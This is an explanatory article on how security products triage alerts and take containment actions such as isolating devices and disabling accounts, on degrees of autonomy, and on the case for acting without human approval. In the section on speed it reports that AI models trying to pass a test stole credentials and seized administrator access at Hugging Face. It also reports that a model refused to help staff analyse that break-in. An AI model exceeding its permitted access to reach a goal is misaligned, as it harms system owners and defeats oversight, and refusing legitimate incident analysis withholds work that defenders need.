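# Autonomous decision-making in cyber security products and human oversight

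## Alerts, containment actions and degrees of autonomy

Autonomous decision-making in cyber security means that a defensive product, rather than a member of staff, judges whether activity on a network is an attack and chooses how to respond. Security tools once mainly produced alerts, which are notices that something may be an attack, and people investigated and responded. Many products now contain a security agent, which is software that uses an AI model to gather evidence, reach a judgement, and propose or take an action such as cutting a computer off from the network or disabling an employee's account. Such an action can stop an intruder in under a minute, but it can also lock out a finance director or halt a hospital's booking system when there is no attack. Vendors, their customers and governments disagree about how much authority to give this software. Some would let it act without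 waiting for a person, others would set its authority according to the type of action, and others want a person to be accountable for each action.

### How an alert moves through a SOC

The work belongs to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the US non-profit research company MITRE, shows that SOCs differ considerably. Some small businesses have no standing team, some large companies run several, and organisations of any size can pay an outside provider. Analysts often work in tiers. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes four: the first monitors and sorts incoming alerts, the second investigates and carries out containment,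 the third hunts for intruders and tunes the detection tools, and the fourth handles policy and the decisions in a major incident.

Suppose an employee opens an email attachment that starts a program, which then tries to log in to other machines. A sensor on the laptop, usually part of an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, logs the new program, the files it opens and the account it uses. A sensor on the network records only that the laptop has begun to contact dozens of machines it had never contacted before. MITRE rates data from devices as generally clearer and more informative than network traffic for both detecting and confirming an intrusion. Network sensors are still useful because printers, visitors' laptops and similar devices carry no security software.

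The records then go to a central log store called a security information and event management (SIEM) platform. It puts logs from many sources into a common format and compares them with rules and with a baseline of ordinary activity. A match with a rule or a departure from the baseline produces an alert. All later steps depend on this stage. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, which hold accounts and check passwords. Events on the other two never reach the store, so neither an analyst nor an AI model can find them by searching it. Loose rules cause the opposite problem of false positives, where harmless activity is judged to be an attack. The Directorate considers false positives the more common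 problem because teams prefer to collect too much.

Triage comes next, when an analyst decides which alerts deserve attention. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. The same paper puts the share of false positives at 80%, 90% and "up to 99%" in different places. *Agentic SOC explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, summarises a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. In that survey, only 27% of organisations received 500 or more alerts a day, and the average organisation left about 28% uninvestigated. A company that sells AI for SOCs commissioned the survey and had no obvious reason to understate the problem. The backlog seems real, but its size depends heavily on the organisation and on what it counts as an alert.

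An analyst picks up the alert about the laptop and investigates, perhaps by checking the attachment against lists of known malicious files, looking for sign-ins by the same account elsewhere, and phoning the employee. The analyst then reaches a verdict of malicious, suspicious or harmless. If the verdict is malicious, the analyst applies a containment action, a control that stops the attack from going further. The slower work of removing the intruder and restoring systems follows. Delay matters because the intruder can move from the first compromised machine to another, and the time this takes is called breakout time.

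### Containment actions

Nearly every containment action takes something away from a user or a service. The table describes how the main ones work in Microsoft Defender, a security suite whose manual includes *Take response actions on a device*. Other vendors offer close equivalents.

| Action | What it does | Effect on the user or service | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | Cuts the device's network connections, except the one to the security service | The user loses the network; an administrator can leave email and Teams working on some systems | An operator releases the device |
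| Contain a device | Makes protected computers refuse traffic to and from a machine that lacks the security software | The machine cannot reach its protected neighbours | An operator releases the device |
| Block an address | Makes protected computers refuse traffic to and from a network address | Any device at that address loses contact with them | An operator undoes the block |
| Restrict applications | Lets only files with a Microsoft-issued certificate run | Other software will not run | An operator lifts the restriction |
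| Disable an account | Suspends the account in the organisation's directory | The person loses the services that depend on that login | Staff restore the account |
| Contain a user | Makes protected computers refuse certain network logons and end remote sessions, while the account stays active in the directory | The person loses remote access to those computers but may keep other services | It lapses within five days, or an operator ends it |
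| Partly contain a critical server | Blocks particular ports and directions of traffic | The server keeps running with some connections closed | An operator undoes the block |

Darktrace, a British security company, offers some narrower measures. It says its product can block one kind of connection from one device, or restrict a device to its "pattern of life", meaning what it normally does. An employee whose device is restricted in this second way could probably carry on with most of the day's work.

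The same action can affect very different numbers of systems and users. Isolating a laptop in the accounts department inconveniences one person. Isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V software cuts off every virtual machine on it. Containing a router can break connections across a network, so Defender displays a warning before an operator does it. Partial containment exists to limit this kind of disruption, because an organisation cannot switch off the servers that check its passwords or look up its network addresses. Reversing an action can also be difficult. Microsoft warns that isolated devices may fail to recover on networks that route web traffic through a proxy, and it supplies a script to force the release of a Windows device that has stopped responding.

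### Verdict and action as separate decisions

A product may reach a verdict autonomously but have no authority to act on it. *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, written for Microsoft under the user name israelcohen (2021), describes how an alert in Defender starts an automatic inspection of a machine's files, running programs, services and settings. The software judges each item malicious, suspicious or clean, and prepares an action to remove or contain each malicious one. The investigation is automatic under both the "Full" and "Semi" settings, but the action runs at once under "Full" and waits for a person's approval under "Semi". Suspicious items also wait for approval under "Semi", according to Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation*.

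Conversely, an analyst can reach the verdict and then start a sequence that isolates the laptop, revokes its user's credentials and blocks the attacker's address without further input.

SOCs appear to treat verdicts and actions as separate decisions. Among the teams already running AI in the survey that Vectra AI reports, 57% had a person review every verdict. When it came to actions, 44% let the AI recommend them for a person to carry out, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions itself, 13% extended this to medium-risk actions, and 13% allowed it only to read and sort. These figures come from about a hundred teams, since only 40% of respondents ran AI in their SOC, and they reflect what managers say about their procedures. Even so, they suggest that customers learn little from the word "autonomous" unless the vendor specifies which decision it covers.

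### From fixed rules to agents

Security software acted on its own long before language models existed. Antivirus programs compare files with signatures, which are patterns drawn from known malicious code, and quarantine any match without human approval. Intrusion prevention systems do much the same with network traffic and drop whatever matches. In both cases, the people who wrote the rule decided in advance what to treat as malicious and how the software would respond. Mohsin and colleagues note that rules of this kind work well against familiar attacks but cannot adapt to new ones.

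Playbooks extended the method from single files to whole procedures. A playbook is a sequence of responses that people write in advance and software runs when set conditions are met. The platforms that run playbooks are called security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms. A phishing playbook might delete a message from every mailbox and reset the password of anyone who clicked the link. The Australian Signals Directorate lists quarantining systems, blocking traffic and revoking credentials among the possible responses. It also warns that a badly configured platform may mistake regular behaviour for an attack and disrupt services by isolating the systems involved. It considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team.

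In April 2017 Darktrace released Antigena, which built a model of normal activity for each user and device and slowed or stopped connections that deviated seriously from it. Darktrace (2017) described a case at a healthcare organisation in which an employee downloaded a malicious file that began to encrypt the computer, and Antigena isolated the machine within thirty seconds. The company called its product the first to react autonomously to threats in progress, which is hard to accept as worded because intrusion prevention systems already did this. The change was that Antigena responded to departures from learned behaviour and needed no description of the attack.

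Microsoft followed in November 2022 with automatic attack disruption, which works on whole incidents rather than single alerts. Defender combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident. It then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls, and contains or disables them. Microsoft reports that in August 2023 intruders at a medical research laboratory connected to a database server and began stealing credentials to reach 55 other devices, and that the product blocked them from all 55. For containment, Microsoft claims a confidence level of at least 99%, meaning that its detectors are right at least 99% of the time when they fire. The figure comes from the company's own production data and does not account for attacks that the detectors miss.

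Language models entered the SOC as readers and writers. Vinay (2025), in *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity*, divides their development into five generations:

- Models of the first generation worked only on text. They could summarise an alert or explain a report on malicious software, but could not look anything up.
- The second generation gained tools, so that a model could query the log store, read the result and revise its plan.
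- In the third, several agents share the work: one triages, one investigates, and one checks the conclusions against the evidence.
- The fourth fixes the format of each tool call in advance and restricts agents to a list of permitted functions.
- The fifth consists of pipelines that investigate with limited autonomy, and these were still at an early stage when Vinay wrote.

Google introduced the term "agentic SOC" on 28 April 2025. Vectra AI found no earlier dated public use, but people had begun searching for the phrase a month before, so Google may not have coined it. *The dawn of agentic AI in security operations* (Chakravarty and Ganti, 2025) announced an agent for Google's security platform that would investigate each alert, give a verdict, and log its evidence and reasoning. It mentioned response, including isolating devices, only in a list of functions that Google believed it could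 automate. *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* (Willner, 2025) announced the triage agent's public preview that November. The agent is now on general release, and analysts keep control of high-impact actions, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

Agents of this kind are new in that they can select a control for a case nobody wrote a rule for. A playbook runs the same steps each time and fails, often silently, when an alert falls outside the conditions its author imagined. An agent uses each piece of evidence to choose what to examine next. Suppose the intruder on the accounts laptop is using the company's own remote-support tool on the afternoon when the laptop's owner runs the payroll. An agent with access to the right records could propose blocking the tool's connections and leaving the laptop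 online, even though no one had foreseen that combination of circumstances.

Some earlier products already had a degree of the autonomy that language-model agents have. Darktrace's software has an "Automatic" setting that picks a response from the details of the alert, for example by blocking only the port that carries suspicious file-sharing traffic. It chooses from a fairly short list of actions, using a model of network behaviour. A language-model agent can draw on a wider range of evidence and tools, but it also introduces new kinds of failure. Vectra AI lists wrong or unrepeatable verdicts as the typical ones, and Vinay points out that an early mistaken hypothesis can lead to a poor query whose results compound the error. Fixing the format of tool calls prevents malformed requests but not well-formed requests for the wrong action.

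### Degrees of autonomy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines three terms for human oversight in its interim guidance on AI agents, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without human review.

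Mohsin and colleagues offer a finer scale of five levels, numbered zero to four, which they adapted from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The last column applies the NCSC's definitions to their examples.

| Level | Example | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | Analysts read raw logs, then block addresses and isolate computers by hand | Does all the work |
| 1: AI-assisted | Software scores alerts by severity and suggests a password reset; an analyst decides | In the loop |
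| 2: semi-autonomous | A detection of malicious software starts an isolation sequence, which waits for confirmation before it touches a critical server or a privileged account | In the loop for critical actions |
| 3: conditionally autonomous | Software removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates computers, and calls an analyst when it is uncertain or the attack pattern is new | On the loop |
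| 4: fully autonomous | Software hunts for intruders, contains ransomware, starts recovery and updates its own detection models; people audit it from time to time | Out of the loop |

Mohsin and colleagues label human oversight inconsistently. They head level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop", although analysts at that level step in only for exceptions, and in the same paragraph they describe the analysts' role as "human-on-the-loop". Elsewhere they assign the on-the-loop role to both level 2 and level 3, even though critical actions at level 2 wait for approval. A customer who reads "human in the loop" in a vendor's brochure could reasonably expect an approval step and find none.

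The paper also expresses autonomy as a number between 0 and 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk, T is the analysts' trust in the system, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Trust depends on how explainable the system is, its past performance and its uncertainty. Human involvement is 1 − A. For a task with complexity 0.5 and risk 0.8, with both weights set to 0.5, autonomy is 0.48 (level 2) when trust is 0.2 and 0.74 (level 3) when trust is 0.6.

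At full trust, the formula's risk term vanishes, so it allows complete autonomy for any action, however destructive. The result can also fall below zero, because nothing requires the weights to add up to one or less. The formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than as a calculation for a SOC to run.

According to Vectra AI's reading of the survey, most real deployments are at levels 1 and 2, with level 3 emerging for narrow classes of action. But customers can often change the level. Darktrace's *Keep the car running* recounts that AAA Washington, a US motoring club, first ran Antigena in a mode that required an operator to approve each action. Darktrace reports that many customers start this way and switch to full autonomy within weeks. They can also limit autonomous action to certain hours, devices or events, so a product that acts alone at night may still need approval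 during the day.

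## How current products choose and apply a control

A security agent gathers evidence about an alert, compares it with the possible explanations, and repeats this until it can give a verdict and choose a control. Products differ in how much of this process they run by themselves, and those that reason most flexibly often have the least authority to act.

In a hypothetical case, an intruder has stolen a finance employee's login and is controlling the employee's laptop remotely while the employee sleeps. At 02:00 the intruder uses the account to sign in to a file server from that laptop, and the SOC sees only the sign-in.

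### The agent's loop

1. Take the alert. The log store raises an alert because this account has never signed in between midnight and 06:00. The agent assigns the alert to itself so that no analyst starts the same work.
2. Add context about the user and the machine. The employee can release payments but has no administrator rights. The laptop runs the standard security software. The financial quarter ends in two days, which makes late work plausible.
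3. Form hypotheses. The employee may be working late, a program may be using a saved password on a schedule, or someone else may have the login.
4. Query for evidence that would separate the hypotheses. An employee at the keyboard would have unlocked the screen shortly before 02:00. A scheduled program would have signed in at the same hour on earlier nights. An intruder would probably need a remote-control program.
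5. Revise. The laptop's records show no unlocked screen and no earlier sign-ins at night, but a remote-support program started at 01:52. The company's help desk uses that program, so the agent adds overnight maintenance as a fourth explanation and searches the help desk's tickets. It finds no job for this laptop.
6. Reach a verdict. By now the account has also tried to log in to two servers it has never used. The agent judges the alert malicious and records the evidence.
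7. Select a control. Isolating the laptop would cut the intruder's present route, but the stolen password would still work from another machine. Disabling the account would make the password useless but leave the intruder's program running on the laptop, where it could capture the next person's login. The agent proposes both.
8. Check permission. The agent's own account needs the technical right to disable users, and the customer's settings must allow it to use that right without approval. A customer might let the agent isolate any laptop but require a call to the on-call manager before it disables someone who releases payments.
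9. Execute. The agent sends one command to the EDR product and another to the directory.
10. Verify. The agent checks that the laptop is offline, that new sign-ins fail and that no other machine shows the same activity. If something is wrong, it goes back to gathering evidence.

The last step matters because a control can fail after the software applies it. Microsoft warns that some organisations run a script that regularly re-enables every active employee's account. Such a script could re-enable the finance account during the attack.

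### The same login under a playbook

Whoever writes a playbook has to decide in advance which sign-ins it should respond to. Suppose it disables any finance account that signs in outside working hours from an unfamiliar device. If an intruder uses the employee's own laptop, the sign-in does not meet the conditions, so the playbook does nothing and the alert waits for an analyst.

Without the condition about the device, the playbook would disable the account within seconds, probably faster than an agent that has to run queries first. It would also lock out every finance employee who works late at the end of the quarter. More conditions would help, such as a check for an unlocked screen and an exception for help-desk jobs, but someone has to think of each one beforehand.

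Playbooks are more predictable than agents. Staff can read a playbook, run it against last month's logs, and see which accounts it would have disabled. An agent may run different queries on two identical alerts, so the customer can restrict its actions but can't predict how it will investigate.

Vendors have begun to blur the distinction between playbooks and agents. Microsoft (2026) uses "playbook" in Perception, its new platform of security agents, for a feature that directs a group of agents towards a chosen outcome. A buyer who knows the older meaning might expect a fixed sequence of steps.

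### A timed example

In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) timed each stage of a research system they built at Indiana University. They argue that a language model is badly suited to judging a whole network, because a mid-sized company can have tens of thousands of machines and over a million recurring connections a day, too much to fit in a prompt. A model that sees only part of the network has to guess whether isolating one machine will cut the intruder off. The researchers therefore used other software for most of the investigation and language models mainly to check and explain the result.

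A counter starts the process when one machine begins more than 25 logins within ten seconds. Software then extracts a map of everything within two connections of that machine, and a neural network condenses the map into 64 numbers. A policy, a model trained by trial and error, uses these numbers to choose the next step: query device records, query the directory, check threat intelligence, examine the firewall, or stop and give a verdict. A fixed rule blocks the verdict until the system has evidence from at least two sources. A critic then checks that the proposal cites enough evidence, and a language model writes an explanation for the analyst.

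| Stage | Median time in seconds | Language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Count logins until the alarm trips | 2.31 | No |
| Extract the map around the machine | 0.08 | No |
| Condense the map into numbers | 0.05 | No |
| Choose the next move | 0.04 | No |
| Check the evidence (critic) | 0.07 | Yes, in the published design |
| Write the explanation | 3.78 | Yes |
| Whole process | 6.33 | |

The medians come from 100 runs on one computer without a graphics processor, using a fairly small language model of eight billion parameters. Writing the explanation took 60% of the time. Most of the rest went to the counter, largely because the researchers fed in ten logins per second, so 25 logins took about two and a half seconds to arrive however fast the software was. The four stages in between took about a quarter of a second in total.

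A real investigation would take longer than 6.33 seconds. The measurement excludes the time needed to query device records or the directory, although the system needs evidence from two sources before it can give a verdict. Vallabhaneni and colleagues say in their abstract that the 6.3-second cycle includes human approval, but they stopped timing when the recommendation appeared on the analyst's screen.

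Even so, the breakdown shows that human approval delays action, because the system needs time to write an explanation and an analyst needs time to read it. If the system acted first and wrote the explanation afterwards, it could act about 3.8 seconds sooner.

SENTINEL-RL would miss the 02:00 login, at least at first, because one sign-in and a few attempts on other servers fall far short of 25 logins in ten seconds. The researchers chose that threshold to catch intruders who rapidly try stolen credentials on many machines, while ignoring the bursts that routine automated jobs produce. An intruder who had one valid password and worked slowly would not reach the threshold.

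The design also does not make clear how the system chooses a control. Vallabhaneni and colleagues write in their introduction that the policy selects containment actions, but four of its five moves gather evidence and the fifth ends the investigation. None of the five is a choice between isolating the laptop and disabling the account.

Their account of approval is inconsistent too. They write that the system cannot change anything on the network until a person clicks a button, but later describe three tiers, in which reversible measures such as quarantining an inbox run automatically once the critic has passed them and only irreversible ones wait for a person. They class disconnecting a computer as irreversible, although a Defender operator can normally release an isolated device with a command. The finance laptop would therefore stay online until an analyst responded.

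After choosing a control, the software must take two further precautions before applying it. It tries the command on a simulated copy of the network to check, for example, that the command would not cut off the only server that looks up addresses. It must also produce a script that reverses the action. Both precautions seem sensible, but the researchers did not measure how well either works or how much time it adds.

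### Microsoft's agents and automatic controls

Microsoft sells two kinds of automation for the SOC, and a customer can run both on one network. Its language-model agents assess information and recommend actions. Separate functions in Defender disable accounts and contain machines without approval, using a mix of graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models. The table shows the status of both kinds after Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2026. "Preview" means that customers can use a function, but Microsoft may still change it substantially.

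| Function | Status | What it does without approval | Default | How a customer limits or reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage Agent | Available | Gives verdicts and closes alerts it judges false | Off until an administrator sets it up | Choose the alert types, change a verdict, or pause the agent |
| Attack Investigation Agent | Available | Reconstructs the attack and recommends controls | Staff start it or set a trigger | People approve critical actions |
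| Attack disruption | Available; device isolation in preview | Contains devices and addresses; disables or contains accounts | On | Exclude accounts, devices or addresses; undo an action; opt out through a support case |
| Predictive shielding | Containing accounts is available; two other actions are in preview | Restricts accounts and machines that the intruder may reach next | Built in for eligible customers | Undo an action |
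| Vulnerability shielding | Preview | Protects machines with known flaws during an attack | On | Protection is temporary, until staff install a patch |

The two agents belong to Perception, a platform Microsoft introduced in July 2026. Microsoft divides it into red agents that look for ways in, blue agents that triage and investigate, and green agents that coordinate repairs. Customers can use only part of the platform. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists four blue agents and a Recon Agent as generally available, with integrations still in preview.

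An administrator first gives the Triage Agent an identity and a set of permissions, which Microsoft advises keeping to a minimum. The agent then starts work as soon as a relevant alert appears. For an identity alert, it needs permission only to read security data and manage alerts, and it cannot disable the finance account.

The agent can still affect the outcome, because it closes any alert it judges to be a false positive. If it mistook the 02:00 login for late work, it would close the alert and an analyst might never look at it. If it judged the login malicious, the incident would stay open for an analyst, who might not arrive until morning. An analyst can overrule any verdict and, for emails that employees report as suspicious, can also save the correction as a lesson for the agent to apply to similar messages.

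In May 2026 the agent covered only three types of identity alert, which did not include unusual sign-ins. By November, Microsoft said it covered about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. That figure is the share of alerts the agent can process and does not measure how accurately it judges them.

The Attack Investigation Agent carries out more of the loop. It searches devices, accounts, email and cloud systems, including activity that raised no alert, and works out what the intruder has compromised. It then recommends responses, such as containing an account or isolating a device, in order of priority. Customers can set a trigger to start this work before an analyst opens the alert. In the 02:00 case, the on-call analyst could find a complete timeline and two proposed controls, neither yet in force.

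#### Attack disruption

Attack disruption could apply those controls itself. It acts on whole incidents and only at high confidence, so the sign-in alone would probably not trigger it. Once the account had tried unfamiliar servers and the laptop showed signs of credential theft, Defender could suspend the account in the company's directory. If the company also keeps a linked directory in Microsoft's cloud, Defender would suspend the account there too.

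Microsoft added automatic isolation of the laptop more recently, releasing it as a preview in May 2026. Isolation lasts for a limited time and applies only to devices in the incident. Microsoft runs any new detector in an audit mode, then introduces it gradually before wide release. Its experts review the system's decisions, and its staff are on call around the clock for anomalous behaviour.

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption is on by default. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, customers who want to opt out of all its actions must open a support case and explain why. They still receive alerts after opting out. Microsoft recommends excluding specific accounts, devices or addresses instead of opting out, though it also advises against exclusions.

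The "Semi" setting could easily mislead an administrator. A customer can apply it to a group of devices, which can make remediation wait for approval after an automatic investigation. But according to Microsoft's setup instructions, attack disruption still acts on these devices without approval. An administrator who chose "Semi" to keep a person in the loop could find that Defender had contained a laptop overnight. Only "No automated response" exempts the group from attack disruption, and it also turns off automatic investigation there.

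Operators can reverse an action by finding it in the history in Microsoft's Action center and choosing "Undo". Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes releasing a device or re-enabling an account after staff have dealt with the risk and finished investigating. That order makes sense for a real attack, but it means an employee locked out by a wrong verdict stays locked out until someone has established that there was no attack.

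Microsoft is also previewing a finer control called Selective Response Actions. It lets customers choose, when they first connect a machine to Defender, which high-impact actions will be possible on that machine. The feature is meant for the most important systems, such as the servers that control logins for the whole organisation. Making this choice in advance seems better than leaving an operator to weigh the risk during an attack.

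#### Shielding accounts and machines before an intruder reaches them

Attack disruption contains accounts and machines that the intruder already controls, while predictive shielding restricts those the intruder has not yet used. Microsoft says that Defender first places the intruder's activity on a map of the organisation's machines, accounts, permissions and weaknesses, then finds everything the activity might affect, and finally uses patterns from past attacks to estimate which path the intruder is most likely to take.

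Suppose an administrator logged in to the finance laptop last week to repair it and may have left credentials there that an intruder could steal. According to Microsoft, if Defender detects signs of credential theft on the laptop, it identifies the powerful accounts that were probably exposed and contains them while staff investigate. The administrator's existing sessions would continue, but new ones would fail.

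This requires more of the software than ordinary containment does, because Defender is acting on a prediction. The administrator has done nothing suspicious, and no evidence shows that the intruder has the password. The prediction may well be right, but the restricted account could belong to the person the SOC calls to deal with the attack.

The other two shielding actions restrict settings instead of people. One prevents a machine from restarting in Safe Mode, which intruders use to get around security software. The second protects Group Policy, which Windows administrators use to send settings to many computers at once.

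Microsoft (2026) reports a case at an educational institution with about two thousand devices and 33 servers, where an intruder tried to use Group Policy to spread ransomware. The company says predictive shielding stopped the attack before the ransomware went out. The case shows why Microsoft wants to act early, because one malicious policy could have reached machines across the institution. But it is a single success that the vendor selected, and it does not show how often shielding restricts people the intruder was not going to target.

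Defender's logs list "Attack Disruption" as the source of both attack disruption and predictive shielding actions, so a customer who wants to count the predictive shielding actions must read the logs carefully. Microsoft tells customers to identify these by the type of action. That works for the Safe Mode and Group Policy restrictions, but both functions use user containment, so the action type alone does not show which function contained a user. The alert behind the action gives more detail, including the machines at risk and the data that Defender used to calculate the risk.

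Vulnerability shielding, the newest of these functions, comes closest to an agent that selects its own control. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), it combines current intelligence about attackers with information about the customer's network to pick the narrowest protection that would work, then applies it autonomously during an attack. Microsoft's reason is that customers can take days or weeks to install patches, while attackers need only hours. The function is on by default, although it is still in preview.

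### CrowdStrike, Google and Darktrace

CrowdStrike, an American security company, announced SafeMind in September 2026. *Autonomous red teaming debuts at CrowdStrike Fal.Con* (Villamil, 2026) describes two models that work against each other. Red Tempest attacks a simulated copy of the customer's network to find routes an intruder could take. Blue Solano then repairs the weaknesses, and the cycle repeats until Red Tempest finds no more routes. CrowdStrike trained Red Tempest partly on 15 years of records from its own incident work.

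SafeMind would help before the login was stolen. Red Tempest might discover that a finance account can reach servers its owner never needs, and Blue Solano might remove that access. The intruder could then reach fewer servers with the stolen password. Unlike a mistaken containment action, a mistake here could permanently remove access that someone uses once a year, and nobody might notice until that person next needs it.

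A customer therefore needs to know whether Blue Solano's repairs go straight onto the live network or wait for a person's approval. Villamil's report of the launch mentions no approval step or default setting. In *AI control plane emerges as George Kurtz details SafeMind* (Villamil, 2026), the summary of an interview with Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, refers to "full SOC autonomy". *CrowdStrike SafeMind Gives Frontier AI To Defenders* (Alspach, 2026) reports a milder description from Kurtz, of a more autonomous way for security teams to protect themselves. Both descriptions express an ambition but do not specify what the software may do on its own.

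CrowdStrike has since paid more attention to control. *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) reports that in November the company launched controls for rogue agents and announced two AI security acquisitions, which it expects to strengthen SafeMind.

Google's triage agent has a narrower role. It would investigate the 02:00 alert and give a verdict, but it leaves high-impact actions to analysts, and disabling an account that releases payments would presumably be one. If nobody is on call, the verdict might be ready in about a minute, but the account might stay active for hours.

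Darktrace's product could respond sooner if the customer lets it act alone at night. The laptop's connections to unfamiliar servers would stand out from its normal behaviour. Darktrace could block only those connections, or restrict the laptop to its usual activity. With the second option, the intruder might lose access to the new servers but keep reading the finance files, because the laptop normally uses the finance file server.

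### How much authority customers grant

The available survey evidence suggests that customers are cautious. In the survey that Vectra AI reports, only 43% of teams with AI in their SOC let it carry out any action itself. The sample was small, so the margin of error on that figure would be roughly ten percentage points even if the teams had been chosen at random, and the respondents may be more interested in the technology than most teams.

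These answers may also miss much of the autonomy already in use. If an organisation has an eligible Microsoft licence and the necessary products, attack disruption can disable accounts unless someone has excluded them or opted out. Managers may not think of this as giving authority to AI, since they never decided to do so. A team could truthfully report that a person reviews every verdict from its new agent, even though an older function on the same network disables accounts without human approval.

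Vendors' own customer stories differ in how much customers leave to the product. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, uses Microsoft's Triage Agent to prepare cases for its analysts, and its security architect told Microsoft that this gives them a foundation for faster decisions. Darktrace describes customers who soon stop requiring approval for each action. Neither vendor has much reason to publicise a customer that tried autonomous action and then withdrew it.

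## The case for acting without waiting for approval

Some people in the security industry think customers should give security software more authority than most now do. They argue that requiring approval can make a network less safe because an attack can spread before anyone approves a response, and that there are more alerts than staff can read.

George Kurtz of CrowdStrike makes the argument about speed most forcefully. In a September keynote, he said that attacks now happen at "inference speed", apparently meaning as fast as an AI model can produce its output, and that defenders have "no time at all" against such an attacker (Alspach, 2026, *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*). *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) urges defenders to take AI "off the leash" so that it can detect and remedy threats at machine speed. Microsoft adds that attackers use AI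 to run attacks in parallel, while defenders too often handle alerts, investigations and responses one at a time.

Kurtz's main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI models that were trying to pass a test stole credentials and gained administrator access to several groups of internal machines. Kurtz says Hugging Face's security tools recorded the activity but did not raise enough alarms to page the administrators, and that the company escaped worse damage only because causing damage was not the models' goal. When staff asked an AI model to help analyse the break-in, its guardrails made it refuse.

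The case supports Kurtz's claim that defenders need capable AI of their own. It is weaker evidence against requiring human approval because, by his account, the delay came before anyone had a containment action to approve.

### How fast intruders move

The average breakout time was 1 hour 58 minutes when CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the 2025 average for criminal groups at 29 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* reports a similar average that ReliaQuest, another security company, found in its customers' incidents. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* covers data theft in more than 750 incidents reviewed by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*,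 collects these and other measures.

| Company | Measure | Earlier figure | 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Average breakout time | 48 minutes in the previous annual report | 29 minutes (fastest: 27 seconds) |
| ReliaQuest | Average breakout time | About 48 minutes in 2024 | 34 minutes (fastest: 4 minutes) |
| Unit 42 | Time from first access to data theft, fastest cases | 285 minutes in 2024 | 72 minutes |

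The two averages are close even though the companies have different customers, so half an hour is probably a fair estimate for the incidents that security companies see. The fastest cases differ by a factor of nine, and each is a single intrusion. Neither average includes intruders who never reached a second machine. The averages also don't show how many intruders broke out in under ten minutes, which is what a customer would most need to know when setting an approval deadline.

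Unit 42's 72-minute figure covers only the fastest cases, according to the wording Columbus quotes, but BusinessWorld presents it as the time attackers now take.

Microsoft gives the example of a 2025 phishing campaign that used EvilTokens, a phishing kit for hire, and ran for about fourteen days. More recently, Microsoft saw "comparable activity" last 85 minutes and grow from 10 targeted users to 3,000. That is more than 200 times as fast, but the ratio compares two campaigns that Microsoft picked, so it does not show how much phishing in general has sped up.

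Kurtz now calls even the 27-second breakout "human speed with better tools". Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, told Columbus that a person at a keyboard issues dozens of commands an hour, while an AI agent issues about 1,500. In one campaign against Argentine healthcare organisations, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins.

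These cases are fast, but they don't support Kurtz's "no time at all". *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) quotes Meyers on another agent that issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. Amazon's security chief described an agent that completed an entire attack in 12 minutes 42 seconds against a decoy system Amazon had set up to attract intruders. A defender who can act within a minute or two could still interrupt attacks of this length.

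### How common AI-run attacks have become

Meyers said in September that CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 attackers using AI agents within 30 days, more than in the whole year before. In October the company reported that it had already recorded three times as many intrusions run by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first. In December Kurtz told CNBC that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*).

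All three figures point to rapid growth, but they measure different things. "AI-assisted" could cover anything from a phishing email that a model polished to an intrusion that agents ran from start to finish. The counts may also be well below the true totals. CrowdStrike could see agents at work in four campaigns because the attackers had left their software in open folders, which more careful attackers would not do.

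Most of the evidence on speed comes from companies that sell security products. CrowdStrike's quarterly revenue had just risen 28% to $1.58 billion when Kurtz gave his interview, and he said the worsening threat was helping the business. ReliaQuest published its breakout figures alongside a claim that AI agents contain attacks in four minutes on average, compared with 16 hours for manual response without automation. That comparison omits the most relevant option here, in which software investigates and prepares the action and a person approves it with a click. Security companies handle thousands of incidents and probably have the best data available. Their commercial interest is a reason to ask which figures they chose to publicise, but not to assume the figures are false.

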